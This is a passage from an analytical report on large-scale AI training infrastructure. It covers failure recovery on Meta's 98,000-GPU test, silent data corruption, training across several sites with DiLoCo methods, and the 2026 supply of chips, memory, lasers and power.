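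2. They set up the all-reduce again without the failed replica. NVIDIA's standard library can't easily change the members of an exchange during a run, so Meta wrote its own version. The servers' CPUs manage the connections and the GPUs still move the data.
3. Each remaining replica checks whether all its GPUs have the complete gradient. If they do, it updates its weights. If not, it discards the gradients and repeats the step.
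4. These replicas continue training while the failed one gets a new server and restarts.
5. The returning replica copies the current weights and other training state from healthy replicas while they work on their next step.
6. At the end of that step, it contributes a gradient of zero. This leaves the sum unchanged, but the returning replica receives the total and makes the same update as the others.

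For example, if the healthy replicas are about to start step 100, the returning replica copies their state from the end of step 99, so they don't have to go back to an earlier step. The returning replica contributes zero to step 100 and trains normally from step 101.

Smaller replicas would reduce the loss from each failure, but each replica must fit the whole model in its memory. Meta has settled on 10 to 20 replicas.

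### What the test on 98,000 GPUs showed

Meta tried the method on 98,000 H100s in four buildings, training a model with several trillion parameters. Each GPU sustained about 450 trillion FLOP per second, whether all 12 replicas were running or only 11. That is 45.5 per cent of the H100's 16-bit peak, slightly better than Llama 3 achieved on 16,384 GPUs, although Salpekar and colleagues don't say which number format they used. The test was short, but it is good evidence that a skilled operator can keep almost 100,000 chips as busy as a much smaller cluster when no hardware is failing.

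Salpekar and colleagues calculate that a failure now stops the whole run for 3 minutes instead of 10. During the other 7 minutes of the repair, 11 of the 12 replicas keep working. The effective training time is then

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80 per cent

For a cluster of 100,000 chips, the increase from 44 to 80 per cent is equivalent to 36,000 chips. At the GB200 rack price given earlier, that many chips would cost $1.5 billion.

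In the test, the run stopped for about three minutes when Meta shut down a replica, and for another 100 seconds when the replica returned. A software bug and a system that smooths changes in power use caused half of the initial stall. Meta had found remedies for both but had not repeated the large test. With the measured stalls, the same formula gives 72 per cent.

Losing a replica also changes how much text goes into each update, which could harm the model. Meta checked this on only 256 GPUs, with models that use three billion parameters per token, and extrapolated the result. In the harshest test, two failures in 11,000 steps each removed three replicas for 4,000 steps. The loss fluctuated more than usual, but the finished models were about as good as those trained without failures. Temporarily lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, reduced the fluctuations.

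Unlike the small test, a run on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 54 steps, with a much shorter absence each time. The test is reassuring because its absences were so long, but it can't rule out a problem that appears only in very large models. Salpekar and colleagues note that Google used a similar approach for its Gemini 2.5 models, with a system that continues on fewer TPUs after a local failure, though Google has published few details.

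### Computing the missing share again

*SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to lose no text when a group fails. Each data-parallel group is assigned its own share of the batch plus several other groups' shares, but normally computes only its own. When a group fails, others that hold its share compute it, and a controller reorders the work to keep the number of extra passes low. The weight update is the same as it would have been without the failure.

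SPARe needs two to three times as much arithmetic per step on average. If one of 600 groups fails, the other 599 can't cover 600 equal shares in one pass, so they all have to make a second. But a job with 600 groups and 20 shares per group can survive an average of 426 failures before it needs a full restart. Ordinary replication would need 20 times as much arithmetic to give the same protection.

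Lee and colleagues simulated 600,000 H100s with a failure every five minutes and a full restart that took one hour. With checkpoints alone, training completed only a few steps. With SPARe, training took 2.3 to 2.9 times as long as a run without failures, compared with 3.9 to 6.1 times for ordinary replication. A developer using SPARe would therefore get only 34 to 43 per cent of the cluster's failure-free output.

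The simulation also assumes that the remaining groups can reconnect in a tenth of a second, whereas Meta's run stalled for minutes. Meta leaves out the missing text, which adds much less overhead, so SPARe makes sense mainly if leaving text out turns out to harm large models.

### Chips that silently give wrong answers

Some faulty chips keep running but return wrong numbers without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. The gradient exchange can spread an error to every replica of the model, and later checkpoints may contain it too. Copying the state of another replica doesn't help if that replica received the same corrupted gradient.

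Meta traced the 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors and silent corruption to seven servers, and some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million.

Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, monitored training jobs at ByteDance for 35 million GPU-hours. They found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, and only three of the incidents caused a visible failure. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have an incident about every 19 hours, and a cluster of a million would have one about every two hours. But the rate isn't fixed. Incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second, after ByteDance had removed many of the faulty GPUs.

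The software calculates the sum of each row of a result in two ways and checks that the sums match. It also compares the results of calculations that training already performs twice to save memory. When a result looks wrong, the software repeats the calculation while the GPU would otherwise be idle. Together, these steps reduced performance by 0.86 per cent.

Testing GPUs before a run is less effective. The manufacturer's diagnostic tests caught only two of eight GPUs that had corrupted data during training. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 such GPUs at ByteDance and found that 40 per cent of the faults appeared around a year after installation. Many of the GPUs produced errors only in particular calculations with particular numbers. ByteDance now finds these GPUs by giving two parts of the cluster the same text and checking whether the results match exactly,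 which has cut diagnosis from days to under an hour.

Once the software detects an error, repeating the latest training step may be enough to repair the damage. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) showed this in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. A developer with good monitoring therefore loses little computing time to silent corruption, but one without it could spend days training a damaged model.

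### From 100,000 chips to a million

Failures come at random, so some gaps between them are much longer than average. If each failure stops the whole run for S minutes and failures come every F minutes on average, the share of time without a stall is

e^(−S/F)

For 100,000 chips with a failure every 18 minutes on average and a ten-minute restart, this gives 57 per cent. Meta's figure of 44 per cent is lower because Meta assumed that failures are evenly spaced.

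The average time between failures, F, equals T/N, so a cluster's output is proportional to N × e^(−SN/T). Output is highest when N = T/S, where the average time between failures equals the length of a stall, S. Adding more chips than that slows the run. At Meta's rate of one failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 chips, T is 1.8 million minutes per chip.

| Recovery method | Stall per failure | Effective time, 100,000 chips | Effective time, 1 million chips | Size with the highest output |
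|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart every chip | 10 minutes | 57% | 0.4% | 180,000 chips |
| Restart one replica | 3 minutes | 81% | 18% | 600,000 chips |
| Restart one replica, with faster detection | 30 seconds | 93% | 72% | 3.6 million chips |

The table assumes that chips fail independently and that stalls don't get longer as the cluster grows. Each replica stays at 8,192 chips and takes ten minutes to repair, so about 4 per cent of replicas are missing at any time. The figures leave out checkpoints and repeated work after a full restart. At Llama 3's lower failure rate, the values for a million chips would be 4, 36 and 82 per cent.

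Full restarts would probably do even worse than this, because setting up connections took about twelve times as long when Meta's cluster grew sixfold. With replicas, the main problem is that a failure in one stalls all the others. The share of replicas under repair stays the same as the cluster grows, but each extra replica adds more of these stalls.

No one has demonstrated a 30-second stall at this scale. It would allow about 10 seconds to detect the failure and 20 to repeat the step, leaving no time for a delay when the replica returns. Fast detection looks feasible, since Meta has a tool that analyses a job of 32,000 GPUs in under five seconds. In smaller jobs, the tool correctly identified the faulty server in 97.8 per cent of about 1,500 failures induced deliberately.

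Developers could also stop making the replicas wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google method in which groups of chips train independently and combine their weights in the background, a piece at a time. Its simulation covered 300,000 chips that each fail once a year, so failures were about as frequent as they would be among a million chips at Meta's rate. Effective time was 57 per cent for synchronous training with full restarts, 80 per cent when the run could continue on the working chips, and 96 per cent with eight independent groups.

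The simulation assumes that reconfiguring the cluster takes tens of seconds, which is much faster than Meta's restart. Models with up to 5 billion parameters trained under simulated failures did about as well as conventionally trained ones. As with Meta's method, the effect on a frontier model is uncertain.

Hardware failures therefore limit clusters that restart every chip after each failure, probably to a few hundred thousand chips. A developer that can isolate failures can build larger clusters, but loses about 20 per cent of its compute at 100,000 chips and perhaps 20 to 30 per cent at a million if stalls fall to half a minute. A rich developer can make up that loss by buying more chips, but only after its engineers have made the recovery software work.

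## Does the compute have to be in one place, or in one run?

Every site has a limited supply of electricity and cooling, which restricts how many chips it can run. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that these limits are forcing clusters of more than 100,000 chips to spread beyond a single data centre. Salpekar and colleagues at Meta also write that a cluster of that size "inevitably spans" several buildings.

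Colossus 2 shows that one site can hold several hundred thousand chips, but few places can supply enough power for that many. If developers can train one model across several sites, the size of the largest site matters less. Much of their computing may not need to be part of one large run.

### What distance costs

Data takes about 5 microseconds to travel each kilometre of fibre, or 5 milliseconds between two campuses 1,000 km apart. This delay rules out tensor parallelism between them, because a model of 100 layers with four exchanges per layer would wait at least 2 seconds for data to travel in each microbatch.

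Gradients can tolerate the delay much better because the campuses exchange them only once per step. Bandwidth is the bigger problem. For example, suppose a developer trains a dense one-trillion-parameter model on 100,000 chips, half of them at each campus. Each chip sustains 4.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the rate Meta measured on its H100s, and each step processes 150 million tokens. A step then takes 20 seconds, including 13.3 seconds for the backward pass.

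Each campus adds up its own gradients, then sends the sum to the other. At 16 bits per value, each campus sends 16 terabits. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulates long-distance fibre and finds that one wavelength of light carries 52 billion such values per second over 1,000 km, or about 0.83 Tb/s. A fibre can carry dozens of wavelengths.

| Link between the campuses | Time to exchange gradients | Length of step | Output compared with a single site |
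|---|---|---|---|
| Two wavelengths | 9.6 s | 20 s | 100% |
| One wavelength | 19.2 s | 26 s | 77% |
| 100 Gb/s | 160 s | 167 s | 12% |
| 5 Gb/s | 53 minutes | 53 minutes | 0.6% |

One campus alone would need 40 seconds per step, so adding the second campus makes training slower if the link carries less than about 480 Gb/s.

The bandwidth that hides the exchange between two campuses follows a simple rule:

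bits per second in each direction = 4 × C / B

Here C is the total FLOP per second of all the chips and B is the number of tokens per step. As in the earlier rule for racks, model size cancels out. A million chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would need about 29 Tb/s, or 35 wavelengths, at the 139 million tokens per step calculated earlier. Google's Virgo network has about 1,600 times that bandwidth between two halves of a single site. Joining two campuses therefore takes far less bandwidth than networking a single cluster, provided only gradients cross between them.

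Distance would matter much more near the latency wall. The shortest possible step in the earlier calculation was 3.6 milliseconds. A 5-millisecond crossing would lengthen it to 8.6 milliseconds and lower the wall to about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is less than a fifth of its earlier value but still far above any current run.

### Which runs have used several sites

In Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs, each replica of the model stayed inside one building, and only the gradient exchange crossed to the others.

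Google has gone further by training frontier models synchronously across several data centres, so a frontier run doesn't have to fit into one. Its 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models describes training Gemini Ultra this way on TPU pods, and its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes the same approach with pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips. Google hasn't published the distances between the data centres or how much efficiency it lost.

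OpenAI said in 2025 that it had pretrained GPT-4.5 in several data centres, but gave few details. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that a dedicated fibre network would connect its Fairwater site in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin, roughly 1,000 km away. Microsoft has not documented a training run across the two. xAI's trouble connecting campuses just over ten miles apart suggests that fibre alone isn't enough.

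| Developer | Sites | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini Ultra and Gemini 2.5 | Several data centres, distances unpublished | Synchronous training of finished models |
| Meta | Four nearby buildings | A short synchronous test on 98,000 GPUs |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.5 | Several data centres | A company statement with few details |
| Microsoft | Atlanta and Wisconsin | An announced network, no documented run |
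| Google Cloud | More than a million TPUs across several sites | A stated capacity, no documented run |

Suppliers are preparing for longer distances. *Marvell details vision of optically-interconnected data centers spanning across thousands of kilometers* (Shilov, 2026) describes equipment that would let cloud companies pool data centres according to their workloads. Marvell, a chip maker, planned to send samples to customers in late 2026. Meta's *OCP Summit 2026* (Sunkad and Baldonado, 2026) presents new open hardware for networks inside and between data centres, including a 102.4 Tb/s switch. Verda's *Datacenter-as-a-Computer (DaaC) and the Path to Global-DaaC for LLM Training* considers joining sites 10 to 1,000 km apart into one virtual cluster. Marvell and Verda, which sells cloud computing, both have a commercial interest in such networks.

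### Training with rare synchronisation

A developer without a fast link can let each site train alone for a while. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a method for this in 2023 called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. One round works as follows:

1. All sites start from the same weights, and each has its own share of the text.
2. Each site trains for H steps in the ordinary way, without contacting the others. These are the inner steps.
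3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The result is its outer gradient, a record of how far H steps have moved each weight.
4. The sites average their outer gradients.
5. They apply the average to the old weights, together with momentum, which carries over part of the changes from earlier rounds. After this outer update, all sites have identical weights again.

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The outer gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, so averaging the two models gives 0.92. Momentum moves the weight further if earlier rounds moved it in the same direction. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that the 2023 experiments produced much better models with momentum than with plain averaging.

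Those experiments used models with at most 400 million parameters. Training on eight groups of chips that synchronised every 500 steps worked as well as ordinary synchronous training, with 500 times less traffic.

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic but not the peak, because each site still sends its whole outer gradient at once and waits for the result. In the trillion-parameter example, a site with a 33 Gb/s link that synchronised every 24 steps would train for 480 seconds and then wait another 480 for the exchange.

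Streaming DiLoCo, published in 2025, removes most of this wait. It divides the weights into fragments and synchronises each at a different step. A site keeps training while a fragment is in transit and applies the updated values a few steps later. It also shortens each transmitted value from 16 bits to 4.

| Method, for a trillion-parameter model on two campuses | Data sent each way | Time available | Bandwidth needed |
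|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous training | 16 Tb per step | 13.3 s | 1,200 Gb/s |
| Streaming every 24 steps, 16 bits per value | 16 Tb per round | 480 s | 33 Gb/s |
| Streaming every 24 steps, 4 bits per value | 4 Tb per round | 480 s | 8 Gb/s |
| Streaming every 100 steps, 4 bits per value | 4 Tb per round | 2,000 s | 2 Gb/s |

Streaming DiLoCo still makes all sites keep the same pace, so one slow or broken site delays the rest. Google's 2026 version, Decoupled DiLoCo, drops this requirement. Each site sends its fragments to a central program, the synchroniser, which runs on ordinary processors. The synchroniser can update a fragment after receiving it from only one site, although it usually waits briefly for other sites.

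The synchroniser weights each site by the number of tokens it has processed since its last update, multiplied by its average number of tokens per step. A site that processed twice as many tokens as another in the same number of steps therefore counts four times as much.

### Quality and scale

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports almost no loss in model quality when Google trained versions of its Gemma 4 models on eight independent groups of chips instead of using ordinary data parallelism. The risk in training at many sites, rather than in one synchronised cluster, is that each site's copy of the model drifts from the others between updates, which could make the final model worse. The table gives average scores without simulated failures.

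| Model and tests | Training tokens | Ordinary training | Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion parameters, text | 1 trillion | 70.1 | 69.8 |
| 5 billion parameters, images | 1 trillion | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Mixture of experts, text | 170 billion | 68.4 | 67.9 |
| Mixture of experts, images | 170 billion | 54.9 | 55.1 |

Encouragingly, the mixture-of-experts model, which uses 2.8 billion parameters per token, matched ordinary training even though each group could balance the load on its experts only locally. Dense models with up to 9 billion parameters also matched it.

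DiLoCo may work better in larger models. Charles and colleagues at Google found in 2025 that its results improved relative to ordinary training as models grew, and that it could use larger batches. The trend with model size was the same in the 2026 experiments.

Google has also tried the method over real distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that a 12-billion-parameter model was trained across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s, more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation. That speedup is plausible because sending 12 billion 16-bit values over such a link takes 38 to 96 seconds, and conventional training would have to do this at every step. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method cut the required bandwidth from 198 Gb/s to 0.84 Gb/s.

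These models are tiny by frontier standards. Training a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10²² FLOP, and xAI's Grok 4 took about 17,000 times as much. The experiments ran on roughly a thousand real chips.

No developer has said that it trained a frontier model with rare synchronisation. Douillard calls the method practical for production-level training but presents it as one of several approaches Google is exploring. *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026) also describes it as research. A developer may still have used the method without saying so.

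The extra compute the method needs at frontier scale is therefore uncertain. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) uses a simulator to estimate this amount, and finds it trivial unless a run has many sites with little memory and slow links. But a simulator can only extrapolate from smaller experiments.

Small rounding errors in the data sent between sites can also build up during training. In Reddy's simulation of a network with 22,000 parameters, rounding each value to 4 bits raised the final loss by 1.8 per cent after 40 rounds. After 640 rounds it raised the loss by 86 per cent, because the sites and the central copy had drifted apart. The penalty disappeared when the central copy applied the same rounded update as the sites. Reddy also trained a language model with 70 million parameters, which tolerated even 1 bit per value early in training. How much precision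 a large model needs late in training is still an open question.

### Old chips and idle chips

Independent sites can use different kinds of chips without making the faster ones wait. Google tested this on a small model, with four groups of TPU v6e chips and four of the older v5p. The slowest group was 18 per cent slower than the fastest, and Google added further random differences in speed.

When the synchroniser waited for all eight groups, the chips did useful work 84 per cent of the time. Without waiting, that share rose to 100 per cent, but the model's average text score fell from 54.4 to 51.4. A short wait that fitted into spare time kept the chips fully busy and gave a score of 55.3. A developer with a mix of chips like the one in Colossus 1 could benefit from this approach, although Google tested only its own TPUs.

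The method can also use chips that are free for only part of the day. In another test, Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model on four permanent groups of chips and added up to twelve more groups intermittently, keeping the total arithmetic the same. With all twelve, training took 62 per cent as long as with the permanent groups alone, compared with 80 per cent for ordinary data parallelism. With four extra groups or fewer, ordinary data parallelism was slightly slower than with none, because adding and removing chips took more time than the extra chips saved.

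### How reinforcement learning divides the work

After pretraining, developers improve a model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The process repeats these steps:

1. Some chips, the samplers, run the current model and generate attempts.
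2. A scoring program assigns each attempt a reward.
3. Other chips, the trainers, calculate gradients from the attempts and rewards and update the weights.
4. The trainers send the new weights to the samplers.

NVIDIA's *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Weight Refit with the Reshard Collective* (2026) explains that samplers generate attempts during training by running the current version of the model. Only the trainers have to exchange gradients at every step. Each group of samplers needs enough chips to hold the model but can work on its own tasks without waiting for the others.

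The traffic between samplers and trainers is modest. If a round produces 100,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, at four bytes per token, the text comes to 4 GB, which a 100 Gb/s link carries in a third of a second. Sending a trillion 16-bit weights back to a distant site takes 160 seconds over the same link, but only one copy has to cross it, because the site's own network can distribute the weights from there.

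Developers can reduce this further by training only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, 2026) describes a system at Hugging Face in which the trainer and samplers run as separate jobs on separate machines. Its smallest adapter takes up a few megabytes, so the machines pass it through ordinary shared storage. An adapter that small changes a model much less freely than full training can.

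Generating attempts can take up a large part of the total chip time. It needs only a forward pass, which is a third of the arithmetic of training on the same tokens, but a model generates text one token at a time, which uses chips inefficiently. For illustration, if samplers reach an MFU of 10 per cent and trainers 40 per cent, generation takes about 57 per cent of the chip time, or 73 per cent if the developer also discards half the attempts. Adding distant samplers can therefore help even when the trainers stay in one cluster.

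Separating sampling from training has drawbacks. Samplers sit idle if they wait for new weights. If they carry on with old ones, the trainers learn from attempts that the current model might not make. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* that even with identical weights, samplers and trainers can get different probabilities for the same token because they calculate them in different ways. Tiny numerical differences can destabilise training.

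Chips also sit idle within a single site. *Google Cloud time-slices accelerators for RL training* (Tarre, 2026) describes software that lets another job use the chips while an RL job pauses between generating outputs and updating the model. In early tests, the software raised the share of time the chips were busy from about 40 to 70 per cent.

### How much computing needs one large cluster

Serving customers doesn't require a large cluster, as Anthropic's use of Colossus 1 shows, and most research experiments don't either. A team can test a hundred ideas on a hundred small clusters that don't need to exchange gradients.

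Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and by Anthropic's estimate less than a third, or under $3 billion, went to serving customers.

The research share can include experiments, reinforcement learning and failed runs as well as large training runs. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments rather than the final training of released models. If Anthropic spends similarly, tightly connected training is less than half of its bill.

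A limit on the size of one run would therefore leave most of a company's chips useful. The company could still try more ideas, generate more attempts and serve more customers. It would mainly lose the ability to pretrain a larger model than its rivals. That loss could be serious, because reinforcement learning starts from the pretrained model and some improvements may appear only at large scale.

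### Whether spreading the work favours rich developers

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) argues that rare synchronisation could help people without large data centres. Its project page says the need for expensive data centres puts advanced AI out of reach for most researchers and concentrates power in a few organisations. The method lets machines keep slightly different versions of the model instead of agreeing exactly after every round, and part of the exchange happens while they compute. With slow links, the chips spend much more of their time working, and training progress is comparable or close to DiLoCo's. The paper tested models of up to about a billion parameters.

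Larger pooled runs exist. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 112 H100s on three continents. OpenAI's documented job on 75,000 GB200s had about 1,700 times the peak capacity of the INTELLECT-1 run.

Pooling reduces the need for a fast network, but it doesn't make the chips cheaper. Matching the OpenAI job would take about 190,000 H100s. At the March 2026 one-year contract price of $2.35 per chip per hour, renting them for 90 days would cost about $960 million, wherever they are.

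Each member of the pool also needs a sizeable cluster, because every site holds a full copy of the model. At about ten bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs 10 TB of memory, or at least 125 H100s with 80 GB each. Universities and small companies could contribute clusters of that size, but individuals could not.

Rich developers gain more from training across several sites than strangers who pool their computers. Google can use idle chips in its own data centres and already has the fibre and the engineers to connect them. Its sites can synchronise at every step where links are fast and less often where they are slow. A group of strangers would also have to agree on who pays, keep enough members online for months and check that nobody submits damaged updates.

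Developers that have money but no giant site of their own may gain the most, relative to their rivals, from training across sites. A company with two sites of 740,000 H100-equivalents each could match the capacity of Colossus 2. Anthropic rents chips from Google, Amazon and SpaceX, so it could in principle combine several such sites. But it would have to train the same model on TPUs, Amazon's chips and NVIDIA GPUs, which is harder than mixing two generations of TPUs.

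Owning the largest single site is therefore a weaker advantage than it looks. A larger total stock of chips is still worth having, but it can't speed up one pretraining run indefinitely. Each site must take its training steps one after another, and each additional site adds more text per round, so the critical batch size still limits how many chips can help.

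## Are chips and electricity available to whoever pays?

A developer that splits a training run across several sites doesn't need one giant site, but it still needs the chips and the power to run them. In late 2026, accelerator parts were scarce, and getting electricity took a long time in many places. A rich buyer could get more of both than a poor one, but it often had to order years ahead, and suppliers didn't always sell to the highest bidder.

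### Where chip production gets stuck

TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the logic chips for nearly all leading accelerators. It prints their circuits on silicon discs called wafers and names each generation of its process after a length, such as 3 nanometres. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply the logic chip with data. TSMC mounts the logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. The finished accelerators need optical links to form a cluster, and a few companies, such as Lumentum and Coherent, make the lasers for these links.

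The main bottleneck in AI chip production has changed several times. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies it as packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory after that. Chiam, Xie and Wang's *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (March 2026) identifies it as wafers, because NVIDIA, Google and Amazon were all moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process at once. They expected AI to take just under 60 per cent of that process's output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027.

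Reports differ on how severe the packaging shortage is. Chiam and colleagues thought it was easing, and TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a forecast that the gap would shrink from about 20 to 10 per cent during 2026. But TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the shortage was limiting customers' growth, and Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, found both wafers and packaging still short in September. A 10 per cent gap would fit all of these accounts.

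Memory may stay scarce the longest. SK Hynix thinks the shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, doesn't expect supply to meet demand before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Both companies profit from high prices, so they have a reason to overstate the shortage.

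Lasers are just as scarce. In an October interview, Lumentum's chief executive, Michael Hurlston, said the company had sold its entire output into early 2029 and would leave about 70 per cent of demand for some products unmet in 2027 (金融界, *订单排到2029年！光通信巨头：缺口高达70%，看不到尽头*, 2026). Indium phosphide, the material these lasers are made from, was still in tight supply in late November (Uko, *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom*, 2026).

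Wafers and memory are therefore the most likely limits on how many accelerators the industry can make. A laser shortage instead limits how many of them a developer can join into one cluster. Without optical links, each rack of chips can still run models for users, but the racks can't be combined for a large training run.

A shortage of parts can exist alongside a surplus of finished servers, such as the unsold NVIDIA servers that The Information described in late November. Chip designers order parts months or years ahead, while a server sells only when a customer has the money and a powered building ready for it. If the surplus lasts, designers will cut their orders and the shortage will end sooner than suppliers say.

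### How long new capacity takes

TSMC needs two to three years to build a factory, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's April 2026 earnings call. On its October call, TSMC gave dates for four new 3-nanometre factories. One in Tainan should start production in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and another in Tainan and one in Japan in 2028. Developing a completely new process and bringing it to full production takes five to seven years.

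TSMC is spending heavily to catch up with demand. 张, in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*, reports that it is building and equipping about 20 factories at once, compared with its usual four or five. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, reports that the company still expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. Wei was more cautious in the account of the same call by Yicai, a Chinese news outlet, which quotes him as saying that he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow because customers kept raising their orders.

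Until the new factories open, an AI company can get more wafers only by outbidding other buyers. That was fairly easy in 2025, when AI companies could outbid makers of phones and laptops. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon together used only about 12 per cent of the world's advanced logic that year. They used over 90 per cent of its HBM and advanced packaging, so they could get more of those only by outbidding one another.

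Chiam and colleagues calculate that redirecting a quarter of the 437,000 wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 would yield about 700,000 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips. At that rate, a million Rubins would need about 156,000 wafers, more than a third of the smartphone total. Most of this smartphone supply will no longer be there to redirect if AI takes 86 per cent of the manufacturing process's output in 2027.

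HBM production is harder to expand because HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory. Ordinary memory has also become so expensive that it earns makers at least as much profit as HBM, so AI companies would have to pay above their current contract prices to get extra HBM. Laser makers are limited by their small wafers, which are two to four inches across, while silicon factories use twelve-inch ones. They still doubled their monthly capacity in 2026, to about 50.7 million units, according to Semiconductor Today's *AI data-center expansion to drive monthly capacity of EML and CW-DFB lasers*.

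### How suppliers choose between customers

TSMC doesn't auction its wafers, so the richest buyers can't simply outbid everyone else. In July, Wei said that customers couldn't survive a sudden four- or fivefold price increase and that he didn't want to squeeze them out of the market. TSMC's gross margin was 67.7 per cent, and he joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86 per cent. Because TSMC charges less than the market would bear, it has to ration its wafers by something other than price.

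TSMC decides whom to supply partly by judging which orders are real. Its customers all submit ambitious forecasts, and Wei said, "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." TSMC checks the progress of customers' data centres, down to the racks, so that its chips don't end up in storage. It has sent teams to inspect construction and power supply in the United States. These checks favour a buyer with a powered building over one with only cash.

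Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* reports that Wei also insists TSMC doesn't "play favorites". Chiam and colleagues call the company a "kingmaker" because it gives AI chips priority over consumer electronics and its decisions determine who can grow. Large customers that commit early do well. Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* estimates that NVIDIA has secured about half of TSMC's 2026 packaging output. 2ooks' *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, notes on an interview with the analyst Dylan Patel, says NVIDIA won more than 70 per cent of 3-nanometre capacity by 2027 because it committed before Google and Amazon, though that figure is second-hand and less reliable.

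Buyers of memory and lasers use money more directly. SK Hynix has signed long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. According to Epoch AI, large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the lithography machines that print the circuits. James (2026) reports in *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material* that NVIDIA invested $2 billion in each of Lumentum and Coherent, which hold most of the world's indium phosphide capacity.

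These deals give the buyer priority, but suppliers still have to make the product. Four months after NVIDIA's investment, Lumentum was shipping over 30 per cent less than customers wanted. Hurlston said that even the two companies together couldn't meet the demand from NVIDIA and others, according to 许 in *InP短缺将比内存更严峻”！Lumentum、SemiAnalysis警告：光互联成AI新瓶颈*.

Most of the companies that make such deals design chips or run clouds. A developer without its own chips depends on how NVIDIA, Google or a cloud company allocates the supply it has secured. NVIDIA has an interest in keeping many customers, since several of the largest are developing rival chips. According to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, NVIDIA helped back a $5.4 billion fund that buys GB200 chips and leases them to xAI.

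### Google's and Amazon's own chips

Google designs its TPUs with the chip company Broadcom, and Amazon designs its Trainium chips through a subsidiary, Annapurna Labs. This lets them avoid paying NVIDIA's profit margin and gives them their own place in TSMC's queue. Chen reports that Annapurna recently gained more 3-nanometre capacity. Other developers that can run their models on TPUs or Trainium also benefit, because they don't have to accept NVIDIA's price or delivery date.

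However, custom chips add little to the world's total supply. TPUs, Trainium and Rubin all need TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers and HBM from the same three companies, so more of one usually means fewer of another. Packaging is a partial exception, because Google and Amazon have started to use Intel's packaging method for some of their chips. Wei welcomed this because it frees capacity at TSMC.

Even Google doesn't have enough computing capacity. In June 2026 it agreed to rent about 110,000 NVIDIA GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October. That is about $11.50 per chip per hour, compared with a September cloud price of $6.75 for a B200. The higher price may partly reflect newer chips and other services, but Google has its own accelerators and plenty of capital, and would be unlikely to pay this much if it could quickly make more TPUs.

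### The power needed by a million chips

The calculation starts from Epoch AI's June 2026 estimates of the computing power supply and the number of chips at Colossus 2.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power per chip | 946 MW ÷ 440,000 | 2.15 kW |
| Computing equipment for a million chips | 2.15 kW × 1,000,000 | 2.15 GW |
| With 20% more for cooling and losses (an assumption) | 2.15 GW × 1.2 | 2.6 GW |

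A site with a million chips of this generation would use about as much electricity as 1.9 million American homes. It would have the computing capacity of 2.5 million H100s, so a site with the capacity of one million H100s would need only about 1 GW.

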